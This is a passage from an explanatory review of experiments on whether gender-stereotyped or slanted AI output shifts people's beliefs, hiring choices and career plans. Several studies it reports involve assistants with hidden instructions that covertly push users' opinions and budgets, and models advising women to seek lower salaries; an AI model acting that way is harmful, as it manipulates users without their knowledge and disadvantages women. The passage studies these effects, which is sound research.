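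Writers are freer to invent in some tasks than in others, and in a story they can make the doctor anyone. Baumler and Daumé note that someone describing a real appointment is unlikely to change the doctor's gender because of a suggested word, though the suggestion might affect how confident the doctor seems. Similarly, a manager writing an appraisal knows who the employee is and what the employee did, but still chooses which achievements to include and how to describe them. The fall in agentic language about women is therefore more relevant to workplace writing than the number of male detectives.

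None of these experiments tested an ordinary chatbot on a task where gender matters. A current model that nobody has told to stereotype would probably be less biased, so its effect on users would be harder to detect. Hossain and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting even a medium-sized agency gap would take about 63 essays about men and 63 about women in each group, roughly three times as many as they had.

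## Whether beliefs change and how long the change lasts

People's opinions can move within minutes towards the views in an AI writing assistant's suggestions, even if they accept none of the suggestions. It is less clear that stereotyped text changes what people believe about men, women and jobs. The strongest experiments with text were about subjects such as social media and the death penalty, and most of the experiments about gender and jobs used pictures. Few of these experiments retested people on a later day.

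### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media in one group and oppose it in the other. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Across all the answers, the difference was a Cohen's d of 0.22. The critical assistant shifted answers the other way, with a d of 0.19.

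Both assistants shifted people's writing by about d = 0.5, so the shift in their survey answers was only about two fifths as large. Some people may have accepted sentences they didn't agree with, but most didn't copy much. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. If the ratio were similar for the career plans that Hossain and colleagues studied, the students' beliefs would have shifted much less than their essays.

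*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. If the standard deviation within each group was 1.2 points, that difference would be a Cohen's d of about 0.4. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new arguments can't fully explain the shift.

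The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group wasn't a random sample. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's position than average, which would make their shift more surprising.

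In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. This fixed a weakness in the earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, who had asked people only afterwards what they used to think. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the position GPT-4 favoured, while the control group's didn't move.

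The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so people would be unlikely to suspect much bias without a warning.

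The failure of the warnings makes it seem less likely that readers who know about a model's bias will resist it. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggested that blunt stereotypes may lead people to suppress their own bias. But readers can see what to reject in a sexist remark, whereas a general warning doesn't identify which suggestions are biased, and each may seem sensible by itself.

### Why stereotypes may be harder to shift

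Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the change in opinions. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinion from what they wrote. They may also find the assistant's arguments easier to recall when they take the survey, in which case the change could disappear once they start thinking about something else.

These explanations fit gender stereotypes less well. Someone who writes that states should abolish the death penalty has argued for a general claim, but a student who writes a career plan for a friend has argued only that a job suits that friend. A manager who writes thirty appraisals with a biased assistant has more examples to generalise from than the student does.

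People also grow up with stereotypes about jobs, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Their result may therefore overstate how easily an assistant changes older beliefs. But in the later experiment, opinions shifted across all the topics, including the death penalty, on which many people have firm views, so opinions can change even on subjects people have long known about.

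The assistants were also far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. In the first study, 86% of the whole sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. These experiments show that text from a language model can change beliefs, but they provide little evidence of how much the milder bias of a current model would change them.

### Estimates after an image search

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson altered the proportion of women in image search results for occupations and asked people to estimate the proportion of women in each occupation. The altered results shifted the estimates by about 7% on average.

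Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias* explains the 7% figure as the share of a person's later opinion that the search results determined. Suppose someone believes that 30% of the people in an occupation are women and then sees results in which 70% are. If the results have a weight of 7% and the old belief 93%, the new estimate is 0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 70, or 32.8%.

A shift of under three points is large for so little exposure. A reader who remembers 1,000 engineers and counts every example equally would need to see about 75 new ones before the new examples made up 7% of the total. People may give extra weight to whatever they saw last, in which case the effect should shrink as time passes. Sean Munson, one of the researchers, claimed only that the results change perceptions "at least in the short term".

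The study measured a descriptive belief that was already fairly accurate. Before people saw altered results, their estimates closely followed the real differences between occupations, with an R² of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then studied their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. Both proportions affected people's responses, as did their own race and gender. A sense of belonging is closer to career choice than an estimate of who works in a field, because a student can know how many women work in engineering and still feel out of place there. The researchers also found that real search results had hardly improved since the earlier study. In a field where half the workers were women, women made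 up about 42% of the people in the pictures, compared with 45% in that study.

### News text compared with pictures

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that some of the same researchers ran before their study of AI-written résumés. Of the 450 Americans they recruited, 423 finished. People in the text and image groups looked up 22 occupations on Google. The text group searched Google News and uploaded a written description of each occupation, and the image group uploaded a picture. The control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

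The researchers compared the strength of each rating regardless of its direction, so −0.5 and 0.5 both counted as 0.5. The image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than the control group's. The text group's differed from the control group's by only 0.001. Replacing Google News with the ordinary Google search page made no difference.

This is the most direct evidence that reading about occupations leaves gender associations unchanged, but one of its limits is that the text often didn't mention gender. A sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, while a photograph of a doctor usually does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded text. A chatbot's story about a nurse usually names the nurse, so it reveals gender about as clearly as a picture does.

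Pictures seemed to have more influence even when the text revealed gender. Participants who uploaded gendered pictures gave ratings with an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for those who uploaded gendered text about the same occupations. This comparison doesn't show whether the gendered text had any effect. Testing that would require comparing its readers with people who read neutral text about the same jobs.

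The experiment was also less precise than the difference of 0.001 between the text and control groups suggests. An equivalence test, which determines how large a difference the data can rule out, excluded only differences of 0.11 or more. The pictures had an effect of 0.06, so the test doesn't exclude an equally large effect of text, even though the best estimate is close to zero.

Participants then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. The text group scored 0.06 higher than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the text and image groups didn't differ significantly. Guilbeault and colleagues regard these results as only suggestive, because IAT scores varied more between their studies than the ratings did.

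Three days later, participants took the IAT again, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. This is evidence that a change caused by pictures can last for days. We can learn little from it about how long the effect of text lasts, because the text group had shown no clear change to begin with.

### AI-generated pictures and implicit bias

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,881 people, who thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts such as "physicist" or "nurse" from a list and saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female. The researchers had made the pictures in advance with Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and controlled how many showed men and women. A baseline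 group saw only pictures of neutral subjects, such as books and a bird.

Everyone then took an IAT, on which higher scores mean a stronger association of brilliance with men rather than women. The test didn't mention jobs, so the pictures could affect the scores only if seeing women as physicists, for instance, changed how people thought about women's intelligence.

| Pictures of each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
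|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral subjects only) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None (IAT only) | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four stereotype-congruent | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three stereotype-congruent, one chosen at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four counter-stereotypic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who saw only stereotypical pictures scored slightly lower than the baseline group, and the 95% confidence interval excludes increases larger than d = 0.16. Forscher and colleagues found an average shift of 0.21 for procedures that directly strengthen an association, so a single session with 48 stereotypical pictures seems to have a smaller effect than those procedures, if it has any.

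Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already too strong for a few more pictures to strengthen it. But the baseline score in Study 1 was only 0.20, well below the range researchers usually call moderate, so it could have risen much further. People may not have associated the pictures much with brilliance.

Counter-stereotypic pictures lowered the scores in Study 1, by d = 0.29 compared with the baseline group, but the evidence became weaker with each repeat of the test. In Study 2, people who saw these pictures scored significantly lower than people who only took the IAT, but not significantly lower than people who saw neutral pictures. In Study 3, they scored slightly higher than the baseline group. A simple average of the three comparisons with neutral pictures gives a reduction of about d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.24, so the true effect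 could be modest or zero.

Sim and colleagues wonder whether people had grown tired of news about diversity and AI by the time of Study 3, which took place in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration. That is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the result and didn't test it. Chance could also explain why an effect this small appeared in one study and not in another.

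In Study 1, none of the sets of pictures significantly affected people's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance either, as measured by their agreement with statements such as that men are more likely than women to have a genius-level IQ.

### Frequent users and sexism

People who used image generators more frequently tended to express more sexist views. In Study 2, frequency of use had a correlation of 0.21 with hostile sexism, so it accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in hostile sexism between people. Its correlation with explicit beliefs about gender and brilliance was 0.19. Sim and colleagues mention long-term exposure to stereotyped pictures as one possible reason, but acknowledge that a correlation can't establish it.

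The researchers randomly assigned people to different sets of pictures, but people decided for themselves how long to use image generators, and those with sexist views may have been more attracted to the technology. Gender could also explain the correlation between use and sexism. Men expressed more sexism than women in Study 1, and if they also used image generators more, the correlation would appear even if the pictures affected nobody. Because the researchers asked about use and beliefs in the same session, they couldn't tell which came first. A better study would follow new users for months and check whether their views changed more than those of similar people who didn't start using image generators.

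### What people want models to show

Even if counter-stereotypic pictures reliably reduced bias, few people would choose them. In Study 3, participants picked the policy they preferred for AI pictures of occupations. Accurate proportions of men and women were chosen by 44%, and equal numbers by 32%, while 18% thought it didn't matter. Only 4% chose counter-stereotypic pictures, and 1% chose pictures that exaggerate existing gaps.

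The wording of the counter-stereotypic option may have reduced support for it. The option was described as showing more women than men in different professions to reduce inequality, even if this didn't match society. The description didn't mention men in female-dominated jobs, although half of the counter-stereotypic pictures in the experiment showed men in jobs such as nurse or receptionist. As worded, the option resembles what many language models already do in fiction, where women outnumber men, so those models may be giving users something that hardly any of these participants wanted.

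The pictures people had just seen affected women's preferences but hardly affected men's. Women who had seen only neutral subjects mostly favoured accurate proportions, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures mostly favoured equal numbers. This might mean that some women would come to like balanced output once they had experienced it, but the researchers asked them only minutes after they saw the pictures.

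Kay and colleagues found that people rated image search results more highly when the images fitted the stereotype of the occupation. A company that tests its products by asking users which output they prefer could therefore unintentionally reinforce stereotypes. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a press release about that study, raises the question of whether search engines should instead help counter stereotypes. Munson hoped that their designers would at least make the choice consciously.

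### How people learn a bias from an AI system

The evidence so far concerns what people believe after a single task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used experiments with a total of 1,401 people to examine whether people become more biased the longer they work with a biased system.

In the first experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad.

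The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers in the training data are "sad" and the faces don't help to predict which ones, the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. When the researchers trained a network on random answers with this slight imbalance, it did that. When they trained one on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. The same reasoning may explain why some language models make every fictional worker in a job the same gender. If nothing else in the prompt indicates whether an electrician is a man or a woman, always choosing the more common gender gives the fewest errors.

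Next, new participants judged groups of faces and at first called 49.9% of them sad. They then did trials in which they gave an answer, saw the biased network's answer, and could change theirs. By the last block of these trials, they called 61.4% of the groups sad in their first answers, before seeing the network's. Comparable participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

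The network may have had more influence partly because its answers were more biased than those of the human partners, who called about 55% of the groups sad. People also trusted it more. The researchers separated the effects of bias and trust by telling some participants that the network was a person and others that their human partner was an AI.

| Partner | Participants believed it was | Share of disagreements in which they changed their answer |
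|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% |
| Person | AI | 32% |
| AI | Person | 17% |
| Person | Person | 11% |

People were much more willing to change their answers when they believed their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. This supports the argument that people adopt beliefs from chatbots unusually easily, but only for a task that they might reasonably expect a computer to do better than a person.

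Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which people's slight bias makes the AI more biased, and the AI then makes other people more biased. The experiment followed the loop from people to AI and back to people, but no one trained a second network on the new answers, so it didn't test whether the bias would keep growing.

In another experiment, participants could not copy the algorithm's answers because they gave their own first. They estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw the algorithm's estimates, which were about 25 points too high on average. Their own estimates were 0.6 points too high before they worked with the algorithm and 2.7 points too high while they worked with it. In a longer version with only the biased algorithm, the increase was 5 points. People also became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

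Participants were still using the AI when they gave these answers, so the experiments show that people learn a bias during use, but not that they would keep it afterwards. People also have few prior beliefs about dots, whereas they have encountered engineers and nurses all their lives.

### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot then tested a belief about who holds a particular job. Participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Each set of three pictures appeared for only 1.5 seconds. Afterward, participants made the same kind of choice again.

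Among people who saw AI pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns called fractals, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13 points. The researchers found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

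The result partly concerns race. The published percentages add up to about 54% of choices going to men of all three groups before the AI pictures and 58% afterwards, so the change for gender alone was a little under 5 points. In the United States, 44% of financial managers are men, so the pictures moved people's choices further from the actual share.

Unlike the judgments of faces and dots, participants made these choices when the AI's output was no longer visible, so the choices fit the definition of belief change. But participants answered the same question shortly before and after seeing pictures labelled as AI-generated images of financial managers. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or assumed that the pictures were meant to be informative. The question also measured only a descriptive belief.

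Glickman and Sharot's results probably differ from those of Sim and colleagues partly because their test matched the pictures more closely. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers and asked about that job, while Sim and colleagues showed 12 occupations and tested an association with brilliance. Wang and colleagues, who found no significant change after people saw mislabelled photographs of women with ovens, also asked about broader matters such as women's competence. Exposure may change what people expect of a particular job more easily than it changes their general view of women.

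### How long a change lasts

Glickman and Sharot consider it an open question whether the bias they produced would last, and Dolan notes that Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Sim and colleagues retested some participants on the IAT after about ten weeks, but report this only in a footnote and an appendix. The main evidence on how long gendered portrayals of jobs affect people is therefore the three-day follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues, which found a lasting effect only for pictures.

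Research on race gives reason to expect that many changes fade quickly. In research published in 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief procedures for reducing implicit preferences for white people over Black people, with 6,321 participants. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days.

Those procedures worked against a common bias, and everyday life may have undone their effects. A change that strengthens a stereotype would meet less resistance, because much of what people see around them agrees with it. But if people's surroundings determine how strong a stereotype is, any increase caused by a chatbot should also fade once the exposure stops, because the surroundings alone wouldn't sustain it.

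Changes in considered opinions can last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that roughly 40% of the persuasive effect of talking to a chatbot about politics remained after a month.

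In both cases, the chatbot argued openly for a position, so people had reasons they could remember. Readers who pick up a stereotype from the names in a chatbot's stories get no reasons for it. A career plan falls between these, because it explains why a job suits one person but not why it would suit women in general. The belief that the friend should be a social worker might therefore last longer than any change in the student's view of women.

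### Repeated exposure

People who use a chatbot at work may encounter its stereotypes every week, so a change could build up even if it fades between exposures. Suppose each month of use shifts a belief by an amount s, and a share r of any earlier change survives from one month to the next. After n months, the total change is

B = s(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the number of months n grows, the total change in belief approaches s / (1 − r), where s is the effect of a single month and r is the share of the change that survives each month. This limit is about 1.7 times the effect of a single month if 40% of the change survives each month, and ten times if 90% survives. The share r also determines how much of the change remains after the person stops reading the text.

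| Share surviving each month | Largest total, in months' worth of change | Left six months after stopping | Left eight years after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 0.4% | Practically nothing |
| 90% | 10 | 53% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 100 | 94% | 38% |

The formula assumes that each month has the same effect, which would stop being true as the stereotype approached its maximum strength. It also assumes that people forget at a constant rate, but forgetting often slows down, so a small part of the effect could last longer than the table indicates.

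All the experiments described here exposed people in a single session, so none measured s or r over weeks of reading a model's text about gender and work. Glickman and Sharot showed that a bias can grow from one block of trials to the next, but the blocks were close together, so people had little time to forget.

The change in the student's beliefs would have to fade very slowly to still matter when the student sits on a hiring panel eight years later. For even half of it to remain without further exposure, about 99.3% would have to last from each month to the next. If a manager writes appraisals with a biased model every week, the change only has to last until the manager's next decision without the model.

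## Whether AI-shaped judgements reach hiring and career choices

People often follow biased advice from an AI system while they can see it. There is much weaker evidence that they keep making unfair decisions once the advice is gone. In one set of experiments, gendered image search results affected hiring choices for unfamiliar jobs a few minutes later. In another experiment, biased advice about rental prices had no detectable effect once people worked without it. Neither study used text about gender and jobs.

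### Advice that people can see as they decide

The strongest evidence that people follow biased hiring advice concerns race. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans screen résumés for 16 jobs, such as construction manager and housekeeper. They had four minutes per job to pick three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. All the candidates were men, because earlier tests of AI résumé screening had found larger differences by race than by gender.

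The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control how biased the advice was. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or ones that favoured neither group. When the system recommended only the two white candidates for a high-status job, about 90% of people's selections contained more white than non-white candidates. When it recommended only the two non-white candidates, about 91% contained more non-white ones. For low-status jobs, people followed one-sided advice about 85% of the time.

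Anyone who picked three of the four suitable candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so the 90% can't be white candidates' share of the interviews. If people took two white candidates 90% of the time, each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate had 55%. Without biased advice, everyone's chance would have been about 75%.

People's own beliefs seem to have mattered little. Neither their scores on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about race and status nor their stated beliefs helped predict their choices. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for a high-status job, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

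The experiment concerns immediate allocational harm. It can't show whether any bias outlasted the advice, because each person's only choice without recommendations came first. It also doesn't show that AI advice will harm women. If recruiters follow a system this closely, who is harmed depends on which candidates it recommends, and the models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested chose women slightly more often than otherwise identical men.

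Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) studied gender bias in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They showed participants eight real biographies without names or job titles, four from one occupation and four from a similar one. For example, participants had to pick the four surgeons from a set that also included four physicians. Each group of four included two women, so a participant who recognised male and female surgeons equally well would show no bias. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the picks of one of two programs trained on such biographies, either a simple one that weighs individual words (a "bag of words") or a neural network.

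The table gives the share of women whom people or programs correctly picked, minus the same share for men. A negative number means they correctly picked a larger share of men. Asterisks mark differences that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Occupation | People alone | Word program alone | People with word program | Neural network alone | People with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.16* | −0.16* | −0.07* | −0.03 |
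| Paralegal | 0.09* | 0.23* | 0.15* | 0.11* | 0.03 |
| Teacher | 0.10* | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

People using the word program became as biased towards male surgeons as the program was, but people using the neural network showed no significant bias in any occupation. Peng and colleagues' own figures show that the network was significantly biased for surgeons, paralegals and physicians, although they describe it as unbiased. People therefore weren't simply copying a fair program.

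People also accepted more of the word program's wrong answers (70% to 81%, depending on the occupation) than of the network's (50% to 66%). Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler program's reasoning was easier to understand, though people saw only its picks. Alternatively, any second opinion may make people think again. Random recommendations also removed the significant bias for paralegals and teachers, but people who saw them became significantly biased towards male surgeons.

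The task was to recognise an occupation, which is easier to score than hiring but doesn't test people's judgement of who would do the job well. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) used a similar task, with explanations that highlighted the words behind each recommendation. According to Baumler and Daumé's summary, highlighting words related to gender made people see the system as less fair and overrule it more, which countered stereotypes. Highlighting words related to the job made their decisions more stereotyped than those people made without the system. An explanation that looks relevant can therefore make biased advice more persuasive.

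People with strong opinions can still be swayed by such advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

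Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave 5.0 points more to education and 6.6 less to public safety. Recognising the chatbot's bias didn't reduce its influence. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues didn't assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the reason.

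People revised the same budget that the chatbot had commented on, and almost half of them had asked for its opinion. The result is therefore another immediate effect, and it involves imaginary money and a political subject. To detect a delayed effect, the researchers would have had to give people a new budget to draw up alone.

### From search results to hiring choices

The experiments that come closest to testing for delayed harm began with image searches and appear in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. The results tended to show more men in countries with more gender inequality. About 90% of the people shown were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

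The researchers then used these proportions in an experiment with 130 Americans. They chose four occupations that few people know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Each person saw image search results for all four. For some occupations 90% of the pictures showed men, and for others 50% did.

Before and after seeing the pictures, people said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then said who was more likely to be hired, and finally saw pictures of a male and a female applicant and chose one to hire. The table shows how often they named or chose a woman. Vlasceanu and Amodio report some of these figures, and the others follow from their test statistics.

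| Question | Pictures 90% men | Pictures 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? (before) | 36% | 39% |
| Who is more likely to do this job? (after) | 31% | 58% |
| Who is more likely to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
| Whom would you hire? | 39% | 64% |

Hiring choices differed by about 25 percentage points depending on which pictures people saw. But the male-dominated pictures hardly changed beliefs, because people already assumed these jobs belonged to men. Most of the difference in beliefs came from the balanced pictures, which made people think of women more often. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced output can weaken a stereotype than that biased output strengthens one.

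It is also unclear which pictures changed the hiring choices, because people made no choice before seeing the pictures and no group saw neutral ones. Vlasceanu and Amodio describe the choices after balanced pictures as more egalitarian, but 64% of those choices were women, which is slightly further from an even split than the 39% after male-dominated pictures.

A second experiment, with 137 people, provides better evidence that biased results can strengthen a stereotype. Sets of pictures showing 90% men shifted beliefs about who does the job about 11 points towards men, while sets showing 70% women shifted them about 32 points towards women. In a third experiment, with 128 people, those who saw mostly women were about 33 points more likely to hire a woman than those who saw mostly men.

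Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether beliefs explained the hiring choices. In the first experiment, the change in who people thought did the job accounted statistically for 66% of the effect on hiring (95% confidence interval: 47% to 92%). This is consistent with changed beliefs leading to unequal decisions. However, the researchers randomized only which pictures people saw, so the beliefs themselves may not have caused the choices. Someone who has just said that a peruker is probably a man may pick the man to be consistent, or because they think that answer is expected.

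The experiments tested the third and fifth links, belief change and decisions, within one session. They didn't test whether the changed beliefs persisted, and people chose between two pictures with little other information. Employers usually know much more about applicants. In 2015, Amanda Koch, Susan D'Mello and Paul Sackett combined earlier hiring simulations and found an average preference for men in male-dominated jobs of only d = 0.13. Extra information didn't consistently reduce this preference, but clear evidence of high competence did.

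### Whether familiar jobs would give the same result

Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar jobs so that people would have few existing associations with them. That makes the mechanism easier to see, but the effect is probably smaller for jobs that people know.

In the study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, search results determined only about 7% of people's later estimates for familiar occupations. At that rate, changing the pictures from 90% men to 50% men would raise the estimated share of women by about 2.8 percentage points. For the unfamiliar jobs, the same change in pictures produced a 27-point difference in how often people thought of a woman. If the effect on hiring choices shrank in the same proportion, the 25-point gap would fall to about 2.6 points. This comparison is rough because participants in one study estimated percentages, while those in the other chose between a man and a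 woman.

Glickman and Sharot found a somewhat larger shift for financial managers, a job most people have heard of. But their participants repeatedly saw pictures for that one job, and were asked who looked like a financial manager, not whom they would hire.

Experienced recruiters are therefore unlikely to react to a few more male engineers the way people reacted to the perukers. Teenagers may be easier to influence because they know fewer occupations. A pupil who first hears of actuaries or hydrologists from a chatbot has little other knowledge to compare with its examples. The same could be true of adults when an occupation is new.

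### When the advice disappears

A study of rental housing is the clearest test of whether biased advice still affects people's decisions after they stop receiving it. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had people act as travel agents who bid for one-night stays in New York. A bid succeeded if it was at least as high as the host's hidden asking price. Lower successful bids earned the agent more money, so people had a reason to predict each price accurately.

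For the first ten listings, four of the five groups saw an AI system's price predictions. Some used a system that predicted lower prices for Black hosts than for white hosts, and others used one that researchers had trained to make much smaller distinctions by race. Half of the people who used AI also saw explanations of how each feature, including the host's race, had affected the prediction. The fifth group worked without AI. The analysis covered 459 people.

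With the more biased system, the typical person bid less to Black hosts than to white hosts, by 8.2% of the client's budget, or about $16 on a $200 budget. With the less biased system, the difference was 0.4%. Explanations increased the difference, perhaps because people took them as evidence that the system had found a real pattern.

The researchers then told people that their free trial of the AI tool had ended, and everyone bid on ten more listings without it. The five groups no longer differed significantly in how they treated Black and white hosts. People had followed the biased predictions while using the tool, but they showed no detectable sign of applying the same bias on their own afterwards.

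Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that people couldn't tell whether the system's pattern was worth learning, because they received no feedback until the end, and that the ten predictions they saw may have been too few. The result also doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 184 people per system, the study was large enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly d = 0.3 but not one of 0.1.

The results may differ from Vlasceanu and Amodio's because the rental bidders had to generalise from the advice they saw. Vlasceanu and Amodio's search results showed who does a job, and the questions afterwards were about the same job. The rental advice gave prices for particular homes, so bidders had to notice the pattern, accept it and apply it to new homes. They also had money at stake and little bias of their own. A manager who reads many slanted appraisals and then writes one about someone new would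 also have to generalise, but would read the appraisals for much longer and could bring existing stereotypes to the task.

### Advice about one's own career

Biased advice can lead a woman to ask for less or aim for something else, so she can lose out even when nobody else makes an unfair decision. The essays that Hossain and colleagues collected contained advice for imaginary people, but real users ask chatbots about themselves. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested the advice that four leading models give to male and female job candidates before a negotiation. They report that the models recommended lower salary targets to women than to men. The models also gave higher priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women, and to pay, mobility and advancement when advising men.

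A woman who follows this advice could lose money that week, and might ask for less in later jobs even without consulting a chatbot again. Born and colleagues tested only the models, so it is unknown how many women would take the advice or change their expectations.

Some users may prefer stereotyped advice. In *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues built two systems that recommend college majors, one that used the gender patterns in its data and one with gender bias removed. The second system was fairer and predicted students' preferences just as accurately. Yet a group of more than 200 college students preferred the biased system on average, and whether they accepted a recommendation was related to how male or female the major seemed to them. Baumler and Daumé cite a study by Krause and colleagues that found a similar preference, especially among women.

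This suggests that many students have gendered preferences before any system advises them, which supports the sceptic's argument that people learn such associations early. The advice could still be harmful, because a system that confirms a preference may discourage a student from considering anything else. The study measured which recommendations students liked, not what they went on to study. Removing bias from a system may also achieve little if students ignore its suggestions. In a follow-up survey, the researchers found that explaining the recommendations could make students more willing to accept them.

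Advice might also limit what people can imagine for themselves. Sina Fazelpour and Meica Magnani call this aspirational harm in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, and they distinguish it from representational harm because accurate or flattering portrayals can also cause it. If a chatbot keeps presenting women as caring, a girl may find it harder to picture a different life, even if she thinks caring is admirable.

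One of their examples is a careers system that tries to encourage girls into science by describing successful women. If it describes all these women as resilient and thriving among men, girls see only one way to succeed. A girl who doesn't recognise herself in that description might consider another field, even though the system has shown her many female scientists. Counting the women in a model's output would not reveal this problem.

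Fazelpour and Magnani expect AI to influence people's aspirations more than books or films do, because its advice is personal and persuasive, the conversations are private and so hard for other people to challenge, and a few companies control the systems. They say the influence also depends on a person's expectations, education, money and support. If they are right, stereotyped text could affect career choices without making anyone think less of women. But their argument is conceptual, and they didn't test how such text affects readers.

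### Job advertisements, teachers and role models

Research outside AI has followed some people to real career choices. Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay published five studies of job advertisements in 2011. Two found more words such as "leader" and "competitive" in real advertisements for male-dominated fields than in those for female-dominated ones. The other three were experiments, each with about a hundred students or fewer. When an advertisement used more masculine wording, students thought more men worked in the job, and women found it less appealing. Women's sense of whether they would belong explained the lower appeal, but their view of their own skills did not.

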